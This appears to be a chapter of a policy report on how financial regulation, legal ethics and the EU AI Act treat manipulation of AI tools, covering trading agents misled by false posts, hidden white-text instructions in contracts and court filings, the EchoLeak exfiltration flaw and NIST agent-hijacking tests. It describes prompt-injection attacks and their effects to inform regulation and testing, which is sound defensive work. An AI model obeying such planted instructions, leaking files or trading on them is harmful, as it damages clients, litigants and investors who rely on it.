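Regulators require some of these defences, mainly the limits on orders, and leave most of the others to the firm. As of June 2026, no regulator had written rules specifically for AI agents that trade retail accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (2026). Regulators were applying older rules, which limit the orders a firm may send, require it to supervise its business and prohibit deceiving investors. None of the main American or EU rules expressly requires a firm to check that a story is true before its software trades on it.

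Most of what regulators have published about AI agents is guidance rather than binding rules, which they can punish firms for breaking. Guidance only describes what a regulator thinks a sensible firm would do.

### Limits on orders in the United States

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, is the most concrete American control on an AI agent's orders. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a private trading venue, or that give customers direct access to one. The broker must reject orders that exceed a customer's preset credit limit, fall outside sensible price and size limits, or look like duplicates. It must also restrict its trading systems to authorised people and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of trades. With few exceptions, the broker must manage these controls itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the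 rule.

The risk management controls apply to every order, whether a trader enters it or a computer generates it, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). These answers are the staff's opinion and aren't binding, but they make it hard to argue that an AI agent's orders are exempt.

The checks look at the order and ignore the reason for it. Most of them would let through the $16,000 order that a false report typically produced in Wang and Saxena's backtest:

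| Check | Likely effect on the $16,000 order |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | None, because the customer can pay |
| Price limit | None, unless the order is far from the market price |
| Size limit | None in most stocks |
| Duplicate check | None at first, but it may stop repeated purchases |
| Trading-volume check | May stop the order in a thinly traded stock |

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, lists the last check as an effective practice in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In a stock that trades $1 million a day, the $16,000 order is 1.6% of daily volume and might pass. If the agents of a hundred customers read the same post, they would together order $1.6 million, more than a normal day's trading, yet a check on each order would pass them all. FINRA also suggests monitoring the combined effect of the pieces of one large order, but that does not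 cover separate orders from a hundred customers.

The customer's own broker may not be the firm that has to run these checks. According to the SEC staff's answers, the rule does not apply to a broker that reaches an exchange or trading venue only through another broker. The second broker may then set one credit limit for the first broker as a whole, and one agent's order would barely count against a limit that covers thousands of customers.

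Brokers also have to watch for manipulation after trades are made. FINRA criticises firms whose reviews miss patterns across customers. Comparing customers' trades could reveal that many AI agents had bought the same small stock within a minute, although the firm might at first suspect the victims of colluding.

FINRA already sees similar losses without AI agents. It describes schemes in which criminals use social-media investment clubs to tell victims which small stock to buy and when, then sell their own shares as the price rises. The criminals have also begun taking over people's accounts to make the purchases. If AI agents acted on a false post, criminals could achieve the same result without persuading a victim or stealing a password, so a broker might reasonably add this possibility to its existing surveillance for such schemes.

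### Supervising agents

FINRA's binding Rule 3110 requires each member firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. FINRA treats its rules as technologically neutral. In October 2026, its chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

The report's advice on AI agents is much softer. Firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to require human approval, and how to record and limit its actions. FINRA warns about agents that exceed their authority or reason in ways that are hard to trace, but its list of agent risks does not mention planted instructions or false news. Its closest advice, which covers generative AI generally, is that firms consider whether their cybersecurity programmes cover data provenance and attackers'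 use of AI. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by FINRA executive Ruppert about how firms use agents, includes agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades, but it creates no new requirements.

For a firm that trades with its own agent, FINRA's most useful suggestion is probably to keep logs of prompts, outputs and the model version. If the log includes the news the agent read, the firm can find the false item even after the author deletes it. A broker cannot do this for a customer's agent because the broker sees only the resulting orders, while the prompt and the news stay with the customer and the model provider.

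The SEC announced on 23 October 2026 that its examiners would review how firms monitor AI in their trading functions, as National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* (2026) reports. Examiners will also check whether firms' controls match what the firms tell investors. A broker that advertises human approval as the default should therefore make sure that it is the default for every way of connecting an agent. These examination priorities describe what examiners will look at and add no duties. According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), the SEC now calls AI "Super Intelligence" under a recent executive order, but the legal standards have not changed.

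Regulators will probably not give firms detailed instructions soon. The head of the SEC division that oversees investment advisers told them not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and said guidance might be "too limited and too late" (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*).

### Model-risk guidance for banks

From 2011, American banks relied on guidance called SR 11-7 to test and oversee their quantitative models. The three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the documents they rescinded. The replacement is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

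The replacement guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC, which regulates national banks, states in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, even for the models the guidance covers. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they plan to request information on banks' use of AI.

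The guidance covers complex methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. Rizvani and colleagues' trading program, which calculates a numerical score, would probably count as a model if a large bank ran it. Wang and Saxena's agent probably would not, because the guidance excludes generative AI, even though manipulated news affected both systems. A bank could sensibly apply the same testing to either kind, since its general duty to operate safely does not depend on the guidance's definition of a model.

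### European rules for firms that trade by algorithm

In the EU, the main binding rule is Article 17 of MiFID II, the directive on investment services. It applies to investment firms when a computer decides matters such as whether to place an order, or its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. This covers a firm whose AI agent chooses its trades. The firm must set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and make sure its systems do not contribute to a disorderly market or aid market abuse. It must also tell its regulator that it trades by algorithm.

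A binding technical standard, RTS 6, adds the details. The firm must test an algorithm before using it and again before a substantial update. It needs price limits, maximum order sizes, a way to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, and real-time monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds. It must also carry out an annual review, and it remains fully responsible for software it buys.

Under RTS 6, testing must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. The standard does not name false news as a condition to test, but a firm that knows its agent sells on any invented report of an arrest would struggle to argue that it had tested properly without trying one. It is also unclear whether a vendor's change to its language model counts as a substantial update by the trading firm, a question the standard's drafters did not have in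 mind. A cautious firm would stay on one version of the model and repeat its tests before switching to another.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and control their technology suppliers. An incident under DORA must be an unplanned event that compromises the security of the firm's systems. A planted instruction that makes an agent disclose client data should meet that test. A false post that misleads an agent probably would not, because nobody broke in and the agent worked as designed. The firm might therefore lose money on a hoax without having an incident to report, though its general duty to manage technology risk would still apply.

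ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, issued a statement in May 2024 on the use of AI in retail investment services. ESMA holds management responsible for a firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them, and warns that AI outputs can be unreliable and that firms may rely on them too much. The statement explains existing duties without adding new ones.

In finance, the AI Act's high-risk list covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, but not trading tools. The Act's robustness requirements for high-risk systems therefore do not apply to an agent merely because it trades shares. They could apply to a separate system that decides whether a customer may borrow to trade.

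Britain kept its own versions of the algorithmic-trading and market-abuse rules when it left the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also has a broader binding rule, the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. The published experiments make harm from false news easier to foresee, so a broker that encourages customers to connect agents might have to warn them or offer an order limit. This is an inference from the general duty, because the FCA has no specific rule on it. An FCA review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, was due to report in the summer of 2026.

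The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has addressed model manipulation and AI agents directly, but not in binding rules. In a July 2024 paper, it warned financial firms that attackers could manipulate generative models. In November 2025, it proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that would cover AI agents and address testing, monitoring and human oversight. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but it can affect how MAS assesses a firm.

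### The law on false posts

Laws against market manipulation apply to anyone, including people with no connection to a financial firm. They differ mainly in what they require the person who posted the material to have known.

| Law | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US, Rule 10b-5 | Deception in connection with buying or selling a security | Intent to deceive, or in most courts recklessness |
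| EU, Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(c) | Spreading information likely to give false or misleading signals about a financial instrument | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading |
| Singapore, Securities and Futures Act, section 199 | False statements likely to induce trades or affect a price | Knew or ought to have known, or did not care |

Someone who invents a takeover to raise a share price violates EU and Singapore law and the US Rule 10b-5. The person does not have to trade or profit, although evidence of a trade helps prove intent. The EU and Singapore can also punish someone who carelessly repeats the story if they ought to have known it was false, but ordinary carelessness is not enough under Rule 10b-5. The maximum fine that EU regulators can impose on an individual for market manipulation must be at least €5 million.

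These laws cover planted instructions less clearly than false facts. A line telling an AI agent to buy a share makes no factual claim, so it may not be a false statement. But Rule 10b-5 also prohibits schemes to defraud, and Article 12 of the EU regulation separately covers behaviour that affects a price through deception. Both may well apply to hidden text, though an instruction in visible type is harder to call deceptive.

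In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a US federal appeals court considered the case of a hacker accused of obtaining a company's results before publication and trading on them. The court held that misrepresenting one's identity to gain access to information is deceptive, but it doubted that merely exploiting a weakness in computer code is. By that reasoning, a forged report from a supposed news agency is deceptive even if only software reads it, but a string of characters that happens to make a model buy might count only as exploiting a weakness. The case concerned stolen information, so a court could decline to extend it to trading agents.

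Satire can move a share price without any intent to deceive. Suppose a comedian posts an absurd story about a company, and every human reader gets the joke, but hundreds of AI agents sell the shares. The comedian knew the story was false but did not intend to deceive anyone, which is a good defence under Rule 10b-5. The EU test is less favourable to the comedian because it also covers whether the information was likely to give a false signal, and it does not specify whether the signal has to mislead people. A court would presumably consider how a reasonable investor would understand the post, but that approach will become less reliable if much of the trading comes from software that does not recognise satire.

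### A customer's agent buys on a false post

Suppose an American customer connects an outside AI agent to a brokerage account and tells it to buy shares on good news. Someone posts a false report that a small company has agreed to a takeover. The share price rises from $10 to $12, and the agent buys 500 shares at $12 without asking the customer. When the company denies the report, the price returns to $10, and the customer has lost $1,000.

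| Party | Fairly settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Market access checks, if it has access; supervision of its own business | Whether its help with agents can amount to a recommendation |
| Model provider | Its contract with the customer; no lying about its product | Whether it must register as an adviser or broker |
| Customer | The trade stands and the loss is the customer's at first | Whether anyone has to repay it |
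| Poster | Liable for knowingly deceiving investors | How the law treats text that deceives only software |

This uncertainty prompted seven House Democrats to write to the SEC's chairman on 23 June 2026. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, asked 13 questions, including what liability AI developers bear and whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes a broker's obligations. In another, they asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents would act on manipulated information, prompt injection or social-media rumours. They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software.

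They asked for answers by 31 July. The personal blog elmerdata found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. Earlier in June, Sen. Mark Warner's office had announced a similar request to the Treasury for clarity about agents in finance (*Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand*, 2026). Neither letter changes anyone's legal duties.

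Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The fund that protects customers when an American broker fails replaces missing assets but does not cover bad purchases. Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. That might help if the agent had bought the wrong share, but here it did what the customer asked.

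Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act limits such terms by voiding any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or its rules. A broker can make the customer accept ordinary investment losses, but it cannot use the contract to escape the market access rule. The customer would still have to show that the broker broke a duty, and an order for $6,000 at the market price is little evidence of that.

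A better argument against the broker would rely on Regulation Best Interest, which requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or an investment strategy. In this example, the customer chose the agent and the agent chose the share, so the broker appears to have recommended nothing. That could change if the customer copied a sample request from the broker's website that told the agent to look for little-known stocks in the news. If the sample named no share, the broker probably did not recommend a trade, but the customer could argue that it recommended a strategy. The customer's argument would be much stronger if the broker had supplied the agent.

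European law might classify the service differently. Since 2012, ESMA has taken the view that a firm provides portfolio management if it automatically executes a third party's trading signals for a client. The firm must then assess whether the trades suit the client. An AI agent's orders resemble such signals, but here the customer arranged the agent and the broker only accepts its orders, so the broker can plausibly say that it is not managing the customer's portfolio. Article 17 may not help the customer much either, because a private investor is not normally an investment firm and a broker that only passes on orders does not choose the trades.

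American law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A model provider that sells a general chatbot can argue that its business is software and that the customer decided to use it for trading. This argument seems stronger for a general model than for one that its maker advertises for trading. The provider could also cite *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that publishers of genuine, impersonal investment newsletters do not have to register as advisers. That argument fits a trading agent poorly, because the agent reads one customer's account and chooses trades for it.

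In September 2026, staff of the American derivatives regulator said that, under certain conditions, they would not recommend action against software providers that fail to register as introducing brokers solely because their software "passively enables" derivatives trading (Mondaq's *Regulation By Rulemaking* (2026)). An agent that decides what to buy is hard to describe as passive. The position also does not cover ordinary shares, so it would not protect the provider in this case.

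Even if the provider does not have to register, the customer could sue it for negligence or for selling a defective product. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in such cases, and the provider's contract will probably limit its liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a bad trade alone would not qualify.

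The customer's most obvious claim is against whoever made up the takeover. In a private case under Rule 10b-5, the customer must prove reliance on the false statement and a loss it caused. The customer never saw the post. A court might treat the AI agent's reliance as the customer's, as it could with a human employee, but the agent is not a legal person and the question is unsettled.

When a share trades in an efficient market, where the price quickly reflects public information, American courts presume that an investor who relied on the market price relied indirectly on public statements about the company. An efficient market is hardest to prove for small companies, whose share prices are also the ones false posts can move most easily.

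The loss is easier to connect to the post in this example, because the customer paid $2 a share too much and the denial removed that $2. Suppose instead that the false report concerned a large company and did not affect its price. The agent buys 60 shares at $100, and the next day they fall 2% along with the whole market. The customer loses $120 and would not have bought the shares without the post, but the lie did not cause the price to fall, so the claim would probably fail even though the manipulation of the agent succeeded.

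Few people would sue over $1,000, particularly if they first had to identify an anonymous poster. The SEC does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, so it can bring a case that no individual victim could afford. It would still need the post and evidence of who wrote it. A customer who wants to complain should keep the agent's log and a copy of the post, since the broker's records may show only an ordinary purchase of 500 shares.

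## What courts, bar bodies and AI law require of legal tools

Financial rules can limit the orders an AI agent sends, but a contract-review tool sends no orders. Most legal duties therefore fall on people, mainly the lawyer who relies on the tool and anyone who plants text for it to read. The EU's AI Act sets technical requirements for some of the tools that courts use, but these don't apply until December 2027 and don't cover most tools that law firms use.

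### Lawyers who rely on a tool

American lawyers answer to their state's rules of conduct, which mostly follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) explains how the Model Rules apply to generative AI, and state bars have since taken the same approach. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, a formal opinion from 2026, holds that AI creates no new ethical duties and that existing ones apply in a new setting. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI agents at the request of the state's supreme court. Neither the ABA's opinion nor California's guidance mentions prompt injection, so lawyers must use their general duties to decide how to handle text planted by an opponent.

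Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes keeping up with the risks of relevant technology. Under California's guidance, a lawyer must check for invented cases, understand a tool's data sources and limitations, and reassess them as the tool changes. When a lawyer uses a tool to review an opponent's contract, that surely includes knowing that the file may contain text written for the tool, and that this text may make the tool wrongly report that a clause is missing. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, warn that lawyers who use AI without safeguards against planted text may be failing in competence and supervision. This is a prediction, since no bar body seems to have disciplined a lawyer for being misled in this way.

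The duty of competence can't reasonably require lawyers to use an injection guard when Heimann and colleagues found none that was usable on contracts. But a lawyer working alone can select all the text in a file to reveal white text, or paste it into a plain text editor, as Bush and Gray suggest. After the publicity about hidden text in 2026, a lawyer who took no precautions would have a weak excuse.

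Bar bodies have long disagreed about whether a lawyer may search a Word file for the other side's hidden text, such as deleted passages and private comments. The ABA allowed such searches in 2006, but Alabama's bar prohibited them in 2007. A search for hidden text addressed to AI has a different purpose and is probably acceptable even under a strict rule. If it turns up a privileged comment that the opponent sent by accident, however, Rule 4.4(b) requires the lawyer to tell the sender.

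Rule 1.6 protects the client's confidences. A tool reading an opponent's contract endangers them mainly through what else it can open at the same time. In 2025 security researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out a user's files without the user clicking anything. Bush and Gray list it among real-world incidents, but Microsoft fixed it and said no customer had been affected. California's guidance prohibits lawyers from letting an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review.

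Rule 1.6(c) requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent disclosure, and under the ABA's official comment, a leak despite such efforts is not a breach. LLRX therefore overstates the duty of confidentiality when it writes that the duty "focuses on the result, not the mechanism". LLRX is closer to the rule when it lists the questions a disciplinary body would ask, such as whether the lawyer evaluated the risk, limited the agent's authority and monitored its work.

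Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require partners to supervise other lawyers and nonlawyer assistance. LLRX expects courts to apply these rules to AI agents as they do to human assistants, while California's guidance bases the duty to supervise software on the duty of competence. Both approaches call for closer supervision of a tool that acts on its own. But comparing a tool to a human assistant can mislead. A paralegal who has learned not to take orders from the other side will remember it, but a model that refused one planted instruction may follow the next. A partner therefore learns less from checking a sample of the model's work than from checking a sample of the paralegal's.

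The duty of candour to the court applies if a manipulated answer ends up in a filing. Rule 3.3 prohibits knowingly false statements, so a lawyer who wrongly tells the court that a contract has no confidentiality clause because the tool missed it has not broken that part of the rule, but must correct the statement after learning the truth. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is stricter because whoever signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, and relying on an AI summary of the contract in dispute would rarely qualify.

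Hidden instructions can also mislead the client. Jablon (2026), in *The Hidden AI Risk Lawyers Can't Afford to Ignore*, imagines one that changes a dollar figure in the summary of a long agreement, which the lawyer then sends to the client for signature.

### People who hide text

Bush and Gray expect an American lawyer who hid instructions in a filing to face sanctions under Model Rules 3.3, 3.4 and 8.4(d), as well as Rule 11. Some rules fit the conduct better than others:

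| Model Rule | What it prohibits | Fit with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Knowingly false statements to a court | Weak, because an instruction states no fact |
| 3.4 | Hiding evidence, or knowingly breaking a court's rules | Depends on the court's rules |
| 3.5 | Unauthorised private communication with a judge | Good, if the text is hidden and aimed at the court's AI |
| 4.1 | False statements of material fact to other people | Better for a false scope claim |
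| 8.4(c) | Dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation | Good, in court and in negotiations |
| 8.4(d) | Conduct that harms the administration of justice | Good, but mainly in litigation |

Rule 8.4(c) seems the most useful because it applies to contracts as well as filings. Bush and Gray point out that professional rules do not bind a business rival who plants text in a demand letter. However, the rival's lawyer cannot knowingly help to deceive the other side, and the rival may face a civil claim for fraud or unfair competition.

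A scope claim in ordinary type is a harder case. If a supplier's lawyer falsely writes that both sides have already settled the liability terms, Rule 4.1 may well apply. The lawyer could answer that a draft clause is a proposal that the other side can strike out. That answer is fair if a human reader would understand the clause as a proposal, but it is weak when the sentence's only function is to stop a machine from checking the terms further.

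Someone without a lawyer is not subject to the Model Rules but still has to sign court filings. In federal court, that signature certifies under Rule 11 that the filing has no improper purpose, and the Connecticut judge relied on a similar state rule. If the opponent asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the filer has 21 days to avoid them by withdrawing the document, but a judge who acts without such a request does not have to allow that time. Rule 11 does not cover discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, although Bush and Gray say it covers discovery responses. Rule 26(g) requires a similar certification for discovery. Courts can also punish bad faith under their inherent powers, whether or not the person is a lawyer.

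### Hidden text as a test or a protest

A person caught hiding text may say they were testing whether the court uses AI, or protesting its use. That purpose can matter, because good faith and Rule 11 both depend partly on what the person was trying to do. The Brazilian and Connecticut rulings held that it is no defence that the hidden text failed to work.

The content of a hidden instruction is probably the best evidence of its purpose. Jablon describes teachers who hid a request for the word "banana" in an essay assignment to catch students who used AI. A litigant could hide a similar marker in a motion, and a ruling that contained the odd word would reveal that a model had drafted it. The marker is believable as a test because it favours neither side. A litigant who hid an instruction to grant the motion could not believably claim to be testing for AI, since such a test would work without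 favouring them.

Even a harmless marker interferes with the court's work without permission and enters the opponent's tools too. The litigant could instead ask the court openly whether it uses AI, or give the clerk a sealed note about the test before filing. Hidden text meant as a protest is even harder to excuse, because a visible paragraph would make the objection better. Disclosing a genuine test in advance should reduce the penalty, and a lenient judge might impose none, but a litigant who calls it a test only after being caught deserves little belief.

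### Guidance for judges

Judges in England and Wales have had an official warning about hidden text since October 2025. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) calls it "white text" and lists it with deepfakes as fake material that judges must be aware of. Hogan Lovells reports that the warning was new in that edition. The guidance also applies to clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff, who may run filings through a tool.

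The guidance protects against white text mainly by telling judges that they "must always read the underlying documents" and are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. A judge who has read the contract will notice if a summary leaves out the liability clause, whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a visible one or an ordinary mistake by the model. The guidance gives no method for finding white text and does not discuss how to deal with the person who wrote it.

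But the guidance also lists summarising large bodies of text among potentially useful AI tasks, and a summary saves less time if the judge still has to read everything. Judges will be most tempted to skip the reading when filings are longest, and the longest filings also have the most room for planted text. The guidance advises against using AI for legal research that the judge cannot verify and against using public chatbots for legal analysis.

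Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution sorts court AI into risk classes, forbids using generative AI to decide cases autonomously, and leaves the judge fully responsible for the decision. Tools that produce text to help draft rulings count as low-risk if the judge supervises the work and settles the final version.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a tool that drafts judgments from the parties' submissions as high-risk, even if a human reviews its drafts. This is the better approach to planted text, because a judge may not notice that a draft is slanted. However, the EU's requirements for judgment-drafting tools have yet to take effect, while Brazilian courts already run software that looks for hidden instructions.

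### What the AI Act requires of court tools

The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, most of which it lists by purpose in Annex III. Point 8(a) covers AI intended for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

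Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout its life. The system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Permission to file a petition does not authorise a litigant to instruct the court's software. Where appropriate, the system's maker must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden instruction in a petition seems to fit this description, even though the Act does not use the term prompt injection.

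False facts and misleading arguments fit Article 15 less well, because a court tool is supposed to respond to what the parties argue. The article could perhaps require a tool to present a party's statement as a claim rather than an established fact, but it can't require the tool to detect which party is lying.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). One reason was that the technical standards meant to help suppliers comply were late. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. That date applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, including Article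 15, and therefore to court tools.

Tools already in use may have longer to comply. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk requirements to older systems only after a significant change in their design. Systems for public authorities, however, had to comply by August 2030 regardless. A court tool installed before the deadline might therefore run for years before it had to meet Article 15, although regular changes to its language model could bring that date forward.

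The Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation in May 2026, show how it would classify particular tools. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators are likely to follow them, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

| Tool | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the parties' submissions | High-risk |
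| Reads the facts of a case and suggests precedents to a judge | High-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword | Not high-risk |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Not high-risk |
| Sorts new claims by type | Exempt, as a narrow or preparatory task |
| Answers procedural questions on a court's website | Not high-risk |
| Helps a party's lawyer prepare documents for a court | Not high-risk |

This classification depends on a tool's purpose, not on how much hostile text it reads. Article 15 does not cover a timeline tool, because the tool only organises evidence, yet planted text in one exhibit might make it omit an important meeting. If the judge works from the timeline, that omission could matter as much as a flaw in the draft judgment. The guidelines partly address this by treating connected tools as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision. A supplier therefore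 could not avoid the rules by selling the timeline tool and the drafting assistant as separate modules of the same product.

### Whether the Act covers a law firm's assistant

Suppose lawyers at a Paris firm use an AI research assistant to read opponents' briefs and find relevant cases. The Commission's draft puts this use outside point 8(a), because a party's lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. If a judge used an assistant designed for courts to do the same work, it would be high-risk, even though the same brief could mislead either assistant.

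Whether a tool is high-risk is less clear when it is sold to both courts and law firms. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that a broadly marketed general-purpose tool is high-risk unless its supplier clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its documentation. A line in the terms of service may not be enough. DLA Piper lists legal research among the uses that can trigger this presumption. That seems right for a supplier that advertises to courts, but too broad for one that sells only to law firms, whose research the draft expressly excludes.

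A lawyer who represents clients may also sit as an arbitrator, and using the same assistant to weigh the parties' arguments would bring the assistant closer to falling under point 8(a). Similarly, under the draft, an expert witness may be acting on the court's behalf if the court appointed them, but not if a party hired them.

The firm in Paris still has a general AI literacy duty, which applies to everyone who uses AI systems at work. The Omnibus weakened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures to support it. Training staff about planted text would be a sensible measure, though the Act does not require it. For the product's security, the firm has to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier and on its own professional duties.

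### Advice without a lawyer

A tenant wants to leave a flat early and uploads the lease to a public chatbot. The lease allows her to leave on one month's notice, but it also contains a sentence claiming that the parties have dealt with early termination elsewhere. The chatbot's answer relies on that sentence and tells her she has no right to leave early. She pays the remaining six months' rent at £1,000 a month, which is £5,000 more than she owed.

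A lawyer relying on the same tool might have made the same mistake, but the lawyer would have had a duty to read the lease, and the tenant could claim compensation for negligence. English solicitors must carry insurance for such claims. A tenant who used a chatbot would first have to discover what the sentence did, then sue either the landlord or the chatbot's provider, which probably states in its terms that it does not give legal advice.

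The judges' guidance for England and Wales acknowledges that chatbots may be the only help some litigants get, and that these litigants rarely have the skills to check legal answers. If a judge suspects that a litigant used a chatbot, the guidance advises asking what checks they made and explaining that they are responsible for what they submit to the court. This is reasonable for invented cases, which anyone can try to look up, but harsher when an opponent has manipulated the chatbot's answer, because the litigant may not know this can happen.

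Rules on who may give legal advice offer uneven protection. In England and Wales anyone may give general legal advice, and only certain work, such as conducting litigation, requires authorisation. American states restrict the practice of law more broadly but differ on when software counts as practising it. Consumer protection law can apply to a provider's advertising. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had marketed a "robot lawyer". The company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a human lawyer. The company could have avoided the order by advertising honestly, even if its service remained just as easy to manipulate.

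The AI Act does little more for the tenant. A legal chatbot for the public is outside point 8(a) because no judicial authority uses it, so Article 15 does not apply. The provider must still tell users that they are dealing with AI. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. But a tenant who knows she is dealing with AI may still not realise that her landlord's lease might influence its answer.

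Standard contracts make this kind of manipulation more worthwhile. A landlord gains little from misleading one tenant, but a company that uses the same lease for 10,000 flats has to write the misleading sentence only once. If someone finds it, the company may face penalties under consumer law and damage to its reputation. However, if the sentence is in visible legal language, it would be hard to prove that the company meant to mislead.

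The tenant may still have good reason to use a chatbot. If she could not afford a lawyer, she would probably have read the lease alone, and she might have missed the termination clause anyway. A provider could reduce the risk by having its chatbot quote every passage that mentions leaving early, including the suspicious sentence, and advise her to take a lease containing such a sentence to a free advice service. No rule in the AI Act's high-risk chapter would require this.

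## How a firm can test a tool and justify its use

Financial and legal rules mostly leave firms to decide how much testing an AI tool needs. A firm can record that decision in an assurance argument, a document in which it claims that a particular tool is safe enough for a particular use and sets out the tests and reasoning behind the claim. Engineers have long written similar documents, called safety cases, for nuclear plants and railways.

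A firm has to test a narrow claim, such as that a contract reviewer misses a liability cap in fewer than 2% of contracts when the supplier has planted text in the file. Nobody can test whether the reviewer is "secure" in general. If suppliers later gain the ability to add documents to the firm's archive, the firm has to test again because the original claim doesn't cover that access.

### Attackers, harms and limits

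The firm starts by writing down what an attacker can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the American standards institute NIST, provides a vocabulary for this and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The firm should include whether the attacker can practise on the tool. For example, a supplier can subscribe to the contract-review tool its customer uses and try different wordings until one works. Someone trying to mislead a private trading agent may see only its trades, or nothing at all.

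The firm then lists the harmful outcomes and measures each one separately, because an average can hide differences in how often they occur and how serious they are. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes experiments on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Five kinds of planted instruction succeeded 57% of the time on average. One made the agent send a harmless email, while another made it steal the user's files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Running a malicious program had a high success rate and stealing data a low one, but even a low rate of data theft matters more than a high rate of harmless emails.

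A firm should set the acceptable rate of each harm before testing, because once it has seen the results it will be tempted to choose a limit its tool already meets. Suppose a firm reviews 2,000 contracts a year, one in 1,000 carries an attack, and 5% of attacks make the tool miss an important clause. The firm should expect one such miss every ten years. If a miss costs £200,000, the average cost is £20,000 a year, which the firm can compare with what the tool saves.

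### Building the cases

Each attacked document needs two comparison copies, one clean and one with a harmless addition, as in Heimann and colleagues' study. Without the copy containing the harmless addition, a guard that reacts to any edit will appear to detect attacks.

A test of a trading agent needs to include true stories of the same kind as the false ones, such as real arrests and takeovers, because an agent that ignored all dramatic news would pass a test made up only of forgeries. The test should also use dates after the model's training data ends, as Na and colleagues did, because that data may identify a famous old story as a hoax or show how a share price moved afterwards.

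The firm should test the whole system, including the software that extracts the text and the screen that displays the answer. Vincent's flaw was in how the product displayed a quotation, so testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

Averages can also make it hard to see an attacker's best options. Wang and Saxena tried 22 invented events on 15 stocks, and the events' average success rates ranged from 22% to 87%. But every event changed the decision in all three runs on at least one stock, and an attacker can choose the stock. These maximums probably exaggerate the danger, because the best of 15 results from three runs each will often be partly luck.

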